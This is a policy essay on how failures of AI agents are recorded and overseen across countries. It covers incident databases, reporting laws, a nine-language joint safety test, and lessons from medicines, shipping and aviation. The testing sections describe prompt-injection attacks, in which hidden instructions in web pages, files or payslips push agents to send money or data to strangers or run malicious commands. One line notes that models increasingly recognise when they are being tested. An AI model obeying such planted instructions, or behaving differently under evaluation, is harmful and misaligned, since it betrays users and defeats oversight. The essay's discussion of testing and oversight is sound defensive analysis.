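The two best-known public databases both collect news stories, but in different ways. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles, which human editors check and group into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents there in 2026. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some search for cases or use machine translation to cover other languages.

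A database like this depends heavily on a few people's time. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes an informal conversation in which one contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. It takes groups of related articles from a news-tracking platform and uses language models to sort them. It classes an event that caused harm as an incident, and one that could plausibly lead to harm, such as the Emirati plan to automate half the government, as a hazard. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked it.

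That is about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database has, but the monitor counts some more than once. It groups articles over four days, so a story published a week later may become a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

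Language is a more serious limitation for this question. *From Incidents to Insights* found that almost all the articles in the AI Incident Database come from English-language media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the OECD's monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, also rely mostly on English-language sources. It adds that such collections favour sudden, alarming events over harms that build up slowly. All the accounts in the study came from journalists, people involved in lawsuits, regulators or platforms, and none came from a child.

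The incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies tell American investors. The databases may therefore miss failures at a local lender in Southland, which is not large and probably not English-speaking.

Figures by country are scarce. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted the incidents in AIAAIC and found that 46.9% were in the United States. The country also accounts for about half of the agent-tool downloads that Stein measured. If other kinds of AI use are similarly concentrated, its high share of recorded incidents may be partly due to more failures, and not only to a bias toward recording American ones. The count alone can't show how much is due to each.

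Outsiders can more easily notice failures in poorer countries where newspapers publish in English. A volunteer in Boston could find a story about a faulty agent in a newspaper from Manila, Nairobi or Lagos, but is much less likely to hear a complaint on a Hausa radio station or read one in a Khmer newspaper.

### Who has to report a failure?

Mandatory reports could reveal failures that never reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the laws that require them:

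| | Who has to report | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers, but not deployers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State officials |

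New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties for the most advanced developers in 2027.

The European rules go furthest, but nobody has to combine or publish the two sets of reports. The definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. Because the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, national authorities may receive few reports for a while. A bank in Frankfurt whose agent wrongly refused loans might eventually have to report it, but a shop whose agent wrongly refused refunds probably wouldn't.

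California's law mainly covers disasters. It could reveal that a developer had lost control of a model, but ordinary mistakes by a lender's agent would fall far below its threshold, whether the lender was in Sacramento or Southland. The law also doesn't require public disclosure.

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI. Other laws may fill part of the gap. For example, many financial regulators require banks to report serious computer failures, whatever software caused them.

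*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that India has no general AI law and no clear plan for one, so it proposes adding AI incident reporting to the rules for telecoms companies. India's cybersecurity and data protection rules don't cover every AI failure. For instance, if a phone company's agent closed the wrong accounts without a hack or a data leak, the company might not have to report it. The proposal would use an existing regulator, but it wouldn't cover lenders or shops.

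In Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia*, two researchers propose an incident reporting network for all of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, along with a common list of the risks from agents and shared methods for testing them. ASEAN's current AI framework is non-binding and has no means of enforcement, and the researchers don't expect that to change soon. The network would therefore depend on governments choosing to report their own countries' failures, and some might hesitate because the first country to report honestly would look the most dangerous.

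### The same agents in nine languages

Tests can reveal faults before anyone is harmed, so they don't depend on victims coming forward. But Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release tests have become less reliable, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. Most multilingual safety tests also cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body, so this is partly a criticism of its own members.

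*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or steal information. In others, a web page or file contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data to a stranger. Other tasks involved dangers that were easy to overlook, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent had to post from a file.

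Two other models judged whether the agent had acted safely. People who knew each language then assessed the same records, so the institutes could see how often the models and the people disagreed. The pass rates below are based on the people's assessments. The averages for the model judges come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work.

| | Average | Range across languages |
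|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Model A passed | 46% | 33–57% |
| Tasks that Model B passed | 23% | 14–35% |
| Tasks on which judge Model C disagreed with people | 23% | 15–36% |
| Tasks on which judge Model D disagreed with people | 28% | 23–41% |

The agents did slightly better in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but the advantage was not consistent. The model used mattered more than the language. Except for users of Model B, this is mildly reassuring for countries where few people speak English.

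The pass rates are less alarming than they look, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. Some translations also broke the tools, for example by changing a name in the task but not in the tool. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. Current models would probably do better.

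The judges' results matter more for whether failures would be noticed. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were too lenient in most languages. When an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, they classified the request as harmless.

A large developer can't read all its records by hand, so it must rely on software like this, as Anthropic did when it searched its test runs. If that software misses more failures in Kiswahili than in English, the developer will know less about what its agents do in Kenya than in Britain, even with identical records from both. But better judges might close much of this gap. Model D's developer says the model supports only English.

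Local participation helps too. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks covering phishing and impersonation. India had no such role, although the test included two of its languages. The list of members of the institutes' network in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) does not include India.

### What worked for medicines

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar reporting chain for decades. A patient develops a rash, a nurse suspects the new pill and fills in a form, and the national regulator passes it on to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. But Mwamwitwa, Fimbo and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program*, cite an estimate that health systems report no more than 5–10% of harmful events. Northland's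 assumed 5% is therefore not especially pessimistic.

Poorer countries report far fewer side effects from medicines. African countries account for under 1% of the reports in VigiBase, according to an estimate cited in *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis*, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. There may be fewer side effects to report, since people who can't get a medicine can't have side effects from it, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

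Low reporting rates can rise, however. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* tracks the share of countries that report vaccine reactions at an adequate rate. In the WHO's African region, that share rose from 15% in 2010 to 57% in 2019, slightly above the European region's 53%.

Tanzania made a determined effort to get more side effects reported. It had collected reports since 1989 but still received very few. At the end of 2018, Mwamwitwa and colleagues started a programme with seven large hospitals. They trained pharmacists, nurses and doctors to recognise side effects and enter them in the database. Pharmacy staff then took turns collecting cases from patients on the wards, and trained staff phoned patients after their treatment ended to ask whether anything had gone wrong.

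The number of reports about medicines in Tanzania rose from 120 in 2018 to 5,099 in 2019, or from 2 to 85 per million people. The medicines had obviously not become forty times more dangerous in a year, so the totals alone could be a misleading measure of danger.

Most of the increase came from Muhimbili National Hospital in Dar es Salaam, which went from 6 reports in the 18 months before the programme to 11,430 in the 18 months after it started. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed, but a rise this large at one hospital is hard to explain without the programme. Training alone was evidently not enough, because three of the trained centres showed no real improvement and sent in only seven reports between them.

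The researchers also found signs in the reports that a new HIV treatment was associated with weight gain and increased appetite, among other effects not listed in its leaflet.

It would be harder to help an agent's victims in this way. A patient usually knows which pill they took, and the packet shows who made it. The bus driver may not know that an agent read his payslip, and even the lender may not know which version of the model it was using that day. The Lowy Institute suggests that ASEAN support global standards for identifying agents and logging what they do. Such standards would let a report identify the agent involved, much as a name and batch number identify a packet of pills.

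### Does dividing by use help?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident counts mean little without an estimate of exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. In their example, they estimate that the number of American conversations in which chatbots responded badly to people thinking about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations with people thinking about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, even as the number of people at risk grew.

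Exposure figures are less helpful for comparing countries. In the earlier invented example, 300,000 firms used agents in Northland and 88,000 in Southland. With 1,000 true failures in each country, the rates would be:

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| True failures per 1,000 firms | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| Recorded failures per 1,000 firms | 0.17 | 0.011 |

Southland's firms actually have more than three times as many failures each, but the country still looks about 15 times safer when recorded failures are divided by use. Dividing by use corrects for how many agents a country has, but not for how many of their failures it misses.

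Mengesha and colleagues suggest that trends are more reliable than totals, because comparing a country with its own past cancels out any constant bias. As Tanzania's figures show, this doesn't work when a country improves its reporting, because it will then seem to become more dangerous, and its government may be blamed for the apparent increase.

### Looking for failures instead of waiting

The Tanzanian programme worked largely because staff asked patients what had happened. Regulators could likewise look for agents' failures at a few "sentinel sites", which they would study closely because they can't study everywhere. An inspector might visit three lenders and check a random sample of their agents' decisions against the original payslips. This would find wrong refusals even if no applicant had complained.

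It need not cost much. If an agent wrongly refuses one applicant in 200, a sample of 600 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake:

1 − (199/200)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Checking 600 decisions at ten minutes each would take 100 hours. The inspectors would need to know how to read a payslip, which is a much more common skill than machine learning.

Sentinel sites could also show how many failures a country's records miss. Suppose inspectors find that one decision in 200 is wrong, and lenders in Southland make 200,000 such decisions a year. That would mean about 1,000 failures a year, and a database that recorded only one of them would be missing 99.9%. The estimate depends on which sites are inspected. Lenders that welcome inspectors are probably more careful than lenders that don't, and results from three banks are weak evidence about ten thousand shops.

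Reporting in local languages would help with cases that people have already noticed. If Southland matched Northland on the last two steps of the chain, because people could complain in their own language and someone passed their complaints on, its average would rise from 1 record to 12.5 without anyone getting better at spotting failures. Machine translation has made such reporting cheaper, but the joint tests suggest that someone who speaks the language should check the results.

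Better reporting would also allow a statistical method that Mwamwitwa and colleagues used to find side effects without knowing how many people had taken each drug. It compares the mix of complaints:

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

For the lender's agent, a is the number of complaints about misread payslips and b is the number of all other complaints. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other agents combined. Suppose 40 of 200 complaints about the lender's agent concern misread payslips, compared with 50 of 1,000 complaints about the others. The ratio is (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (50 ÷ 950) = 4.75, so complaints about payslips are far more common than one would expect, and somebody should investigate.

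The Tanzanian researchers took a ratio seriously only if they had at least five reports of the same problem and could be reasonably confident that the true ratio was above 1. With one record a year, Southland would never meet those conditions on its own. Half a dozen countries with the same agent and the same fault might collect five reports between them, which is a practical argument for a regional network like the one proposed for ASEAN. The method can mislead if a newspaper story prompts a rush of similar complaints, and it can't detect a fault that all agents share.

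Regulators can also watch which tools agents have, as Stein did in the trial with Britain's financial authorities. This needs no cooperation from deployers and can give early warning. Programmers published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their chatbots. A regulator in a small country could follow the same public sources and notice, for example, that agents were starting to make payments in that country. Downloads only roughly indicate how much a tool is used. They could help Southland decide which lenders to visit, but an inspector would still have to compare the payslips with the decisions.

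## Can safety norms reach the places where agents are used?

If Southland has nobody to compare payslips with decisions, its borrowers depend on rules that someone else enforces. Those rules could reach them in four ways:

- A developer's home country holds it responsible for its agents wherever people use them.
- A large market sets conditions for anyone who wants to sell there.
- A country that receives a service from abroad inspects it.
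- Countries that are short of experts share them.

Shipping and aviation have relied on such arrangements for decades, long enough to show where each tends to fail. For AI agents, most are still proposals.

### Port inspections and flags of convenience

Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, called its flag state, which is responsible for making the ship follow international safety rules. Many owners choose a country they have no other connection with, known as a flag of convenience, because it taxes them less or lets them hire cheaper crews. The registry earns a fee from each ship, which gives it a reason not to be too strict. People fear something similar with AI agents, where companies would pick their own supervisors and the supervisors would want their business.

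In 1982 fourteen European countries got round this problem by signing the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a voluntary agreement to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. If inspectors find a dangerous fault, the port can detain the ship until the owner fixes it, even if the flag state objects. The agreement now has 27 members, which enter their inspection results in a shared database.

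Members can't inspect every ship, so they concentrate on the risky ones. According to the Paris MoU (2026), they put each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list, based on how many of its ships they detained in that time. A ship's risk profile then depends partly on which list its flag is on. High-risk ships can expect an inspection about every six months, while low-risk ones may go two years without one.

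A small registry could look bad through bad luck, so the traditional formula leaves a margin for chance. A flag goes on the black list if:

detentions > 0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

A detention rate of 7% counts as tolerable. A flag with 100 inspections goes on the black list if it has 12 or more detentions. To get on the white list, it must be below 7% by a similar margin, which means two detentions at most. A flag with only 30 inspections can't make the white list even with no detentions, because 30 inspections are too few to rule out good luck. Not all flags of convenience do badly, and Liberia's has long been on the white list.

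IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* reports that members made 16,474 inspections in 2025, found faults in 9,879 of them and detained ships in 688. They also issued 19 bans from their ports. The detention rate was 4.18%, compared with 4.03% in 2024 and 4.25% in 2022. Port inspections therefore seem to contain substandard ships more than eliminate them, although the rate would also stay up if inspectors got better at choosing which ships to inspect.

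Other regions run similar schemes. The US Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) reports 77 detentions from 8,999 safety examinations, a rate of 0.85%. Asian and Pacific countries carried out a record 35,546 inspections, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. A shipowner can't avoid inspectors altogether without giving up most of the world's trade.

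Germany could check the Manila company's refund agent much as a port inspects a visiting foreign ship. Its officials could ask the German shop for the agent's records and, if they showed serious enough problems, order the shop to stop using it. But the Southland lender's agent serves only local borrowers, so other countries couldn't check it this way. Foreign port inspections also miss ships that sail only domestic routes. The deadliest peacetime disaster at sea, the 1987 sinking of the Doña Paz, involved a Philippine ferry on a domestic route.

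### What would an AI inspector check?

Ship inspectors work from detailed international rules and can tell, for example, whether a fire door works. There are no comparable rules for AI agents yet, though researchers have suggested what to look for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared technical systems that would link actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists human approval for certain actions, automatic monitoring, a way to shut an agent down, and IDs that auditors could look up.

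At the Southland lender, these ideas might become five questions:

- Which agent made this decision, on which version of the model, and which company answers for it?
- Which decisions need a person's approval, and how often does that person say no?
- Can the lender switch the agent off and still process applications?
- Can it find and reverse every decision affected by a fault?
- Does a random sample of decisions match the payslips?

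The second question would help reveal automation bias. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, warns that adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically improve results. It says oversight still lacks measurable requirements for when people should intervene and how they can reverse an action.

The panel also cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read. The agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. An inspector could check for a similar weakness by submitting a test payslip with a hidden instruction to approve the loan.

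The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has several projects on agents. Its *Agentic AI Evaluation*, run with two universities, starts from the premise that any system of liability or oversight needs a reliable way to measure what agents do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a workshop it held with Brookings, covers risks that arise when agents from different companies interact. For example, if borrowers' agents learned which wording got the lender's agent to approve a loan, an inspector who tested only the lender's agent might find nothing wrong.

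An inspection of an agent is out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model, unlike an inspection of a fire door, which will probably still be accurate a month later.

### Rating the regulator

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has audited its member states' aviation regulators. Its auditors check whether a country has an aviation law, enough trained inspectors, a proper licensing system and the ability to resolve the problems it finds. Together, these come close to defining oversight capacity. ICAO publishes the results but can't ground aircraft.

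The United States can do more, because airlines want to fly there. Since 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sorted foreign regulators into two categories, according to whether they meet ICAO's standards. If a country's regulator falls short and is placed in Category 2, the country's airlines can't add American routes, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own names. These limits apply even to a well-run airline, which gives it a reason to lobby its government for better inspectors.

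India's cabinet approved 75 more inspectors after American assessors found shortcomings, but the country lost its top rating less than two weeks later, in January 2014. It regained the rating in April 2015. The Philippines took longer, from 2008 to 2014.

The American rating has an advantage over port inspections because India's new inspectors could also check planes that never leave India. It therefore protected Indian passengers outside the FAA's authority.

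The United States or the EU could similarly rate how well countries supervise agents that serve its residents. Contact centres in Manila would then want the Philippines to have a competent AI regulator, and that regulator could inspect local lenders too. The UNU article on governance arbitrage proposes a different condition for market access. Developers would keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models. A passport would show whether a developer had done this work properly, but it wouldn't give Southland any more inspectors.

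Ratings put pressure only on countries with something to lose. A bad rating could hurt the Philippines' outsourcing industry, but Sudan has little to lose from one. The country issuing the ratings may also have other motives. For example, American officials might give the Philippines a bad rating because they want call-centre jobs to return to the United States.

Low-capacity countries can also pool their experts. Several Pacific island states share aviation inspectors through the Pacific Aviation Safety Office in Vanuatu, because few of them could keep a full set of specialists busy. Six countries whose lenders use the same loan agent could share one testing team. The UN panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes, and secondments of technical staff to regulators. Pooling may be the cheapest of the four routes, but if a country's law doesn't let anyone act on what the shared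 experts find, they can only advise.

### Rules that follow the product

When a country orders a safety fix for a type of plane designed there, international rules require it to tell every country where planes of that type are registered. A developer's home country could have the same duty for agents. Then, if a British bank discovered that its loan agent misread weekly payslips, regulators in Lagos would hear about it even if nobody in Nigeria had complained. The EU's and California's reporting rules require reports only to their own authorities.

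A developer could easily meet such a duty for an agent that runs on its own computers, because it knows who its customers are. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a warning but wouldn't know which lenders needed to read it.

Someone else might know. Many companies that run open-weight models rent the computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. They would have four roles:

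- protecting models and data from theft
- keeping records of who uses how much computing power
- verifying customers' identities and some facts about what they are running
- cutting off customers who break the rules

Providers already collect much of the necessary information so they can bill customers. Heim and colleagues think providers could use it to estimate how much computing power a job uses and tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. More detailed checks, such as verifying whether a customer had run a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data.

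A cloud provider in Virginia could therefore probably tell that the Southland lender was running a model, but not that the model misread payslips. Its records would be more useful after a failure, when they could show that a lender who denied using an agent had rented the machines. But the provider may have no reason to look, because the proposal concerns the most advanced systems, which need vast computing power, and a loan agent might run on one rented machine. The proposal also excludes ready-made models that a provider hosts for its customers, although Heim and colleagues say the same methods could help there.

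The plan needs many countries to join, or customers will rent computers in countries that haven't. The paper's main test case was a US executive order under which cloud providers would have identified foreign customers and reported some of those customers' largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Who takes part in the talks, and what binds them?

None of the main international processes can yet force a developer or deployer to do anything.

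| | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, eight of them from African countries | A preliminary report in July 2026, with a full one due in 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members; 163 countries came in 2026 | A summary by the co-chairs |
| AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 | Governments, companies and researchers | A voluntary declaration |
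| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, with Kenya the only one from Africa | Joint tests and advice on methods |
| G20's Carolina Principles | Ministers from the largest economies | Non-binding principles |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if Britain can persuade it | Nothing yet |

The UN processes include the most countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no part in major discussions of AI governance. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, so many of those 118 must have been there. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

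A seat there carries little power. The General Assembly set up the panel to assess evidence without recommending policies, and the dialogue to exchange ideas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement from Geneva, including that AI has both promise and risks and that no single government can govern it alone. Nobody would have to change an agent to comply with them. A treaty might not help much either. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that speakers in Geneva said many African countries sign treaties but don't implement them at home.

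The G20 has fewer members but far more of the world's AI. In September 2026 its ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, proposed by the United States. China and Russia supported them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), and leaders were due to adopt them in December. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* favours existing regulators and laws, asks governments to consider what they lose when adoption is slow, and preserves national sovereignty. The Star reports that the principles also call on countries to avoid creating new AI regulators, but the published text says only that new rules should fill gaps that existing law can't.

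Less than three weeks later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered his country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

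- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Southland needs this kind of pooled expertise, but the offer concerns the most advanced models, and Southland's immediate problem is a lender with a faulty agent.

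Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the compact needs American and Chinese support. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. Still, Britain could argue that agents are the sort of gap that the Carolina Principles allow new rules to fill. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) also found that successive G20 presidencies had deliberately kept AI talks separate from members' other disputes.

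A voluntary compact could still be useful. The Paris Memorandum is voluntary too, and it works because each member can detain a ship under its own law, using existing treaty safety standards. By contrast, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If other members also wait, they could all sign the compact and have no domestic law to enforce it with.

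### Who should write the rules?

Supporters of common minimum rules argue that countries don't need identical laws to trust each other's checks. The UNU article compares this to shipping containers, which made trade easier once everyone agreed on their size. Governments would agree on which risks are unacceptable and recognise each other's certificates. A country with few experts could adopt an international technical standard instead of inventing its own. Just Security argues for basing the global governance of agents on existing international law, which would avoid years of negotiating a new treaty.

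The obvious worry is who sets the standard. If a governance passport cost $200,000 a year, a company with revenue of $1 billion would hardly notice, but a ten-person firm in Nairobi with revenue of $400,000 would spend half its revenue on it. Critics made this argument well before agents spread. Around the time of Britain's AI summit in 2023, The Logic quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as warning that heavy rules could leave a few American and Chinese companies in control. Meta had an interest in lighter rules because it released open-weight models, but the warning may still be right.

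Governments have the same suspicion of each other. Just before the G20 ministers met, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. When Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, it cut off its European allies too. After seeing this, a government may prefer an open-weight model because nobody can revoke its access.

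Other governments put access and growth first. The Carolina Principles express this view most clearly, and the argument is a strong one in a country where people would often have no service without AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, urged ministers to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. He has a commercial interest in the matter, and his approach requires regulators to have some way to find out about harm when it happens. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes a different emphasis in Geneva, where participants wanted developing countries to be able to shape and govern AI as well as get access to it.

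India doesn't fully fit any of these camps. The Trump administration had rejected central control of AI by international bodies before the G20 summit in November 2025. At the summit, Prime Minister Modi called for a global compact on AI and said that systems affecting human life, security or public trust must be auditable, according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. Yet his government dropped its own approval rule for AI tools.

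The camps disagree less about record-keeping than about approval before launch, which delays access and favours companies with lawyers. Requiring a lender to keep its agent's records and show them to an inspector has little of either effect. Critics of incumbents and supporters of rapid adoption would therefore have fairly little to object to in a common minimum that began with records, though companies that regard their logs as trade secrets would probably still complain.

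### Influence, or only evidence?

Countries that use agents early will be the first to find out what goes wrong. Whether they can act on that knowledge depends partly on who has the right to investigate.

Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed the plane can take part. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Ethiopia is a poor country, but it had legal control of the evidence from its crash and an airline that Boeing wanted as a customer. It sent the flight recorders to France instead of the United States. China and several other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did.

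No such rule covers agents. If a loan agent failed in Southland, the developer could examine the records in California and fix the fault without telling Southland anything. The evidence would come from Southland, as it came from the families in Kano, but people in another country would decide what to learn from it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity may lose the chance to influence standards. Kenya has shown that a fairly small institute can avoid this, since its fraud tasks became part of the joint tests. Countries with large markets also have leverage, because a developer would hesitate to refuse regulators in a country with as many users as India. Small countries would have to bargain together, perhaps through the African Union, which is a member of the G20.

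ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) argues that governments in the Global South should help decide what data agents log, who can query it and when agents may operate. The best time to ask for this role is before a ministry or a large bank signs a contract for an agent, while the developer still wants the sale. Once a bank relies on the agent for thousands of loans, the government would have to threaten to switch it off, and the developer would know how much damage that would do.
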